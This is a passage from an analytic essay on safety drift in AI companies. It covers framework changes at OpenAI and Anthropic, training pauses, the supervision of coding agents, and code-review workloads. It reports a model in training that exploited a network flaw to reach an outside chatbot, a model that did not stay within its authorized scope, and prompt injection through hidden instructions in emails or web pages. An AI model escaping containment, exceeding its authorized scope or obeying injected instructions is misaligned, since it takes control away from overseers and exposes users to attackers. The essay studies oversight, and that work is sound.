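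The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to stop developing any model that reached its "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it disclosed that a model called Astra might have reached the level for cybersecurity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It did keep many Astra-related projects on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard.

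The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests because it could now improve and release models more often, and its tests had to keep up. It planned occasional deeper studies to check the automated tests. Shorter reviews could be just as good if the automated tests catch the same problems, but an outsider would need to know how many problems the shorter reviews missed to judge that.

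Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic had no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new version also added regular risk reports and published safety plans.

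These changes only partly resemble the drift Rasmussen described. They moved a limit under competitive pressure, and each company could give a sensible reason. But the companies announced the changes, so critics could object at once, whereas nobody at Alaska Airlines considered the end-play check separately when the interval between checks grew.

### Two pauses and a model held back

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It said its monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the growing risks of testing models internally. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes the vice president in charge of research and safety as saying that staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long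 that took.

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and reached an outside chatbot. A separate AI model that monitors the training noticed the problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds, and the company blocks all jobs if that system fails.

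OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Holding back a finished model is stronger evidence against drift than adopting a new policy, because the company gives up measurable revenue. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, but later delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to safety incidents.

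Barkett and colleagues' test gives a fairly clear pattern when applied to these decisions.

| Decision | Direction | What prompted it, by the company's account or by timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's competitor clause, April 2025 | Looser | Possible releases by less careful rivals |
| OpenAI's new rules on self-improving and misaligned models, April 2025 | Tighter | Growing abilities of its models |
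| Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge, February 2026 | Looser | Rivals that would not pause |
| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Tighter | The Hugging Face attack and the abilities of new models |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Tighter | A model's escape to the internet |
| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tighter | Results of internal tests |

The decisions that loosened limits coincided with competition, while those that tightened them coincided with information about safety. Drift and learning therefore both seem to be at work. However, six prominent decisions at two companies are a small sample, and companies may be more willing to publicize a pause than a shortened test.

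The pattern also fits Rasmussen's point that people learn to control hazards that do moderate harm fairly often. OpenAI tightened its controls after visible incidents that killed nobody. This is less reassuring for a hazard whose first visible incident would be a catastrophe.

### When users stop approving every action

Supervisors outside the AI companies face a similar choice between speed and checking. A programmer using an AI agent can approve each command before the agent runs it, or switch on automatic approval and step in only when something looks wrong.

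Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. New users used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with some 750 sessions of experience used it in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also increased with experience, from about 5 per cent of the agent's turns to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy from approving every step to watching for trouble.

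The interruptions are evidence against the simplest account of eroding oversight, that people gradually stop paying attention. But switching to automatic approval would by itself lead users to interrupt more, because they could no longer stop a bad command by refusing to approve it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who dislike the agent probably quit before their 750th session. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions users catch.

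Requiring a user to approve every action may protect less than it seems to. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The user would have to spot one harmful action about every five days, among about 999 harmless ones. The air traffic controllers over the Potomac had a similar problem with their alerts. If the user has stopped reading the requests, approving them automatically removes little protection, and she might do more good by watching the few actions that can't be undone.

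Moving a person from approving actions to watching them has its own danger, though. Dobbe describes the death in May 2016 of a driver whose Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the road. The NTSB found that the car's design let drivers disengage for long periods, although the system could not recognize a truck crossing its path. Dobbe also cites other researchers' warning that human oversight can become a rubber stamp, so that human operators are blamed for failures they could hardly have prevented.

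### Reviewing twice as much code

Companies usually have a second programmer review each change to their software. AI agents can write changes much faster than people can read them, so reviewers may become the bottleneck.

Suppose a team's reviewers have 40 hours a week to review 80 changes, or 30 minutes each. One change in ten contains a serious fault, and a reviewer who spends t minutes on a change misses its fault with probability exp(−t/15). The reviewers then miss about one of the eight faults each week. If AI agents double the output to 160 changes and faults are just as common, the same 40 hours allow only 15 minutes per change. The reviewers now miss about six of the 16 faults each week, more than five times as many as before.

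The reviewers could instead keep spending 30 minutes on each change and let a queue build up. If one reviewer had been busy 45 per cent of the time, doubling the work would raise that to 90 per cent. By the formula used for the hospital scanner, the average wait would grow from about 25 minutes to four and a half hours. Everyone waiting for a review would then have a reason to ask for quicker ones.

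Spending more review time on risky changes could recover part of the loss. Suppose the team knows that 40 of the 160 changes are risky and contain 12 of the 16 faults. If reviewers spend 40 minutes on each risky change and under seven on each of the others, they miss about 3.4 faults, compared with six when they treat all changes alike. This is close to the best they can do in 40 hours, but it is still three times as many missed faults as before. To get back to one missed fault, the team needs more hours, better tools or fewer changes.

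The team's records could contribute to drift, because they would show every change reviewed and twice as much work done. People might come to regard the shorter review as normal, as they did at the loan centre. A manager could measure the quality of oversight directly by occasionally planting a known fault and recording whether reviewers find it.

### The absence of an attack

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to the use of AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Language models sometimes make mistakes, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads, which the agent may then follow. Rehberger argues that companies nevertheless let agents act on a model's output as though it were reliable. They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security, and the shortcuts they took to release a product sooner become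 normal practice.

Attacks are harder to predict from past experience than a burnt O-ring. An agent's handling of 10,000 harmless emails is almost no evidence of how it would handle a malicious one, and an attacker can wait until agents control something worth stealing. Even a long safe record is therefore weak evidence of safety unless somebody was trying to break the system during that time.

Rehberger argues from examples and did not measure whether users or companies have become less careful. Being less careful is also sometimes reasonable, since an agent working on copies of files in a sandbox can do little harm even if an attacker takes control of it. But a user who gets used to automatic approval there may leave it on after connecting the agent to her email, through which an attacker can reach it.
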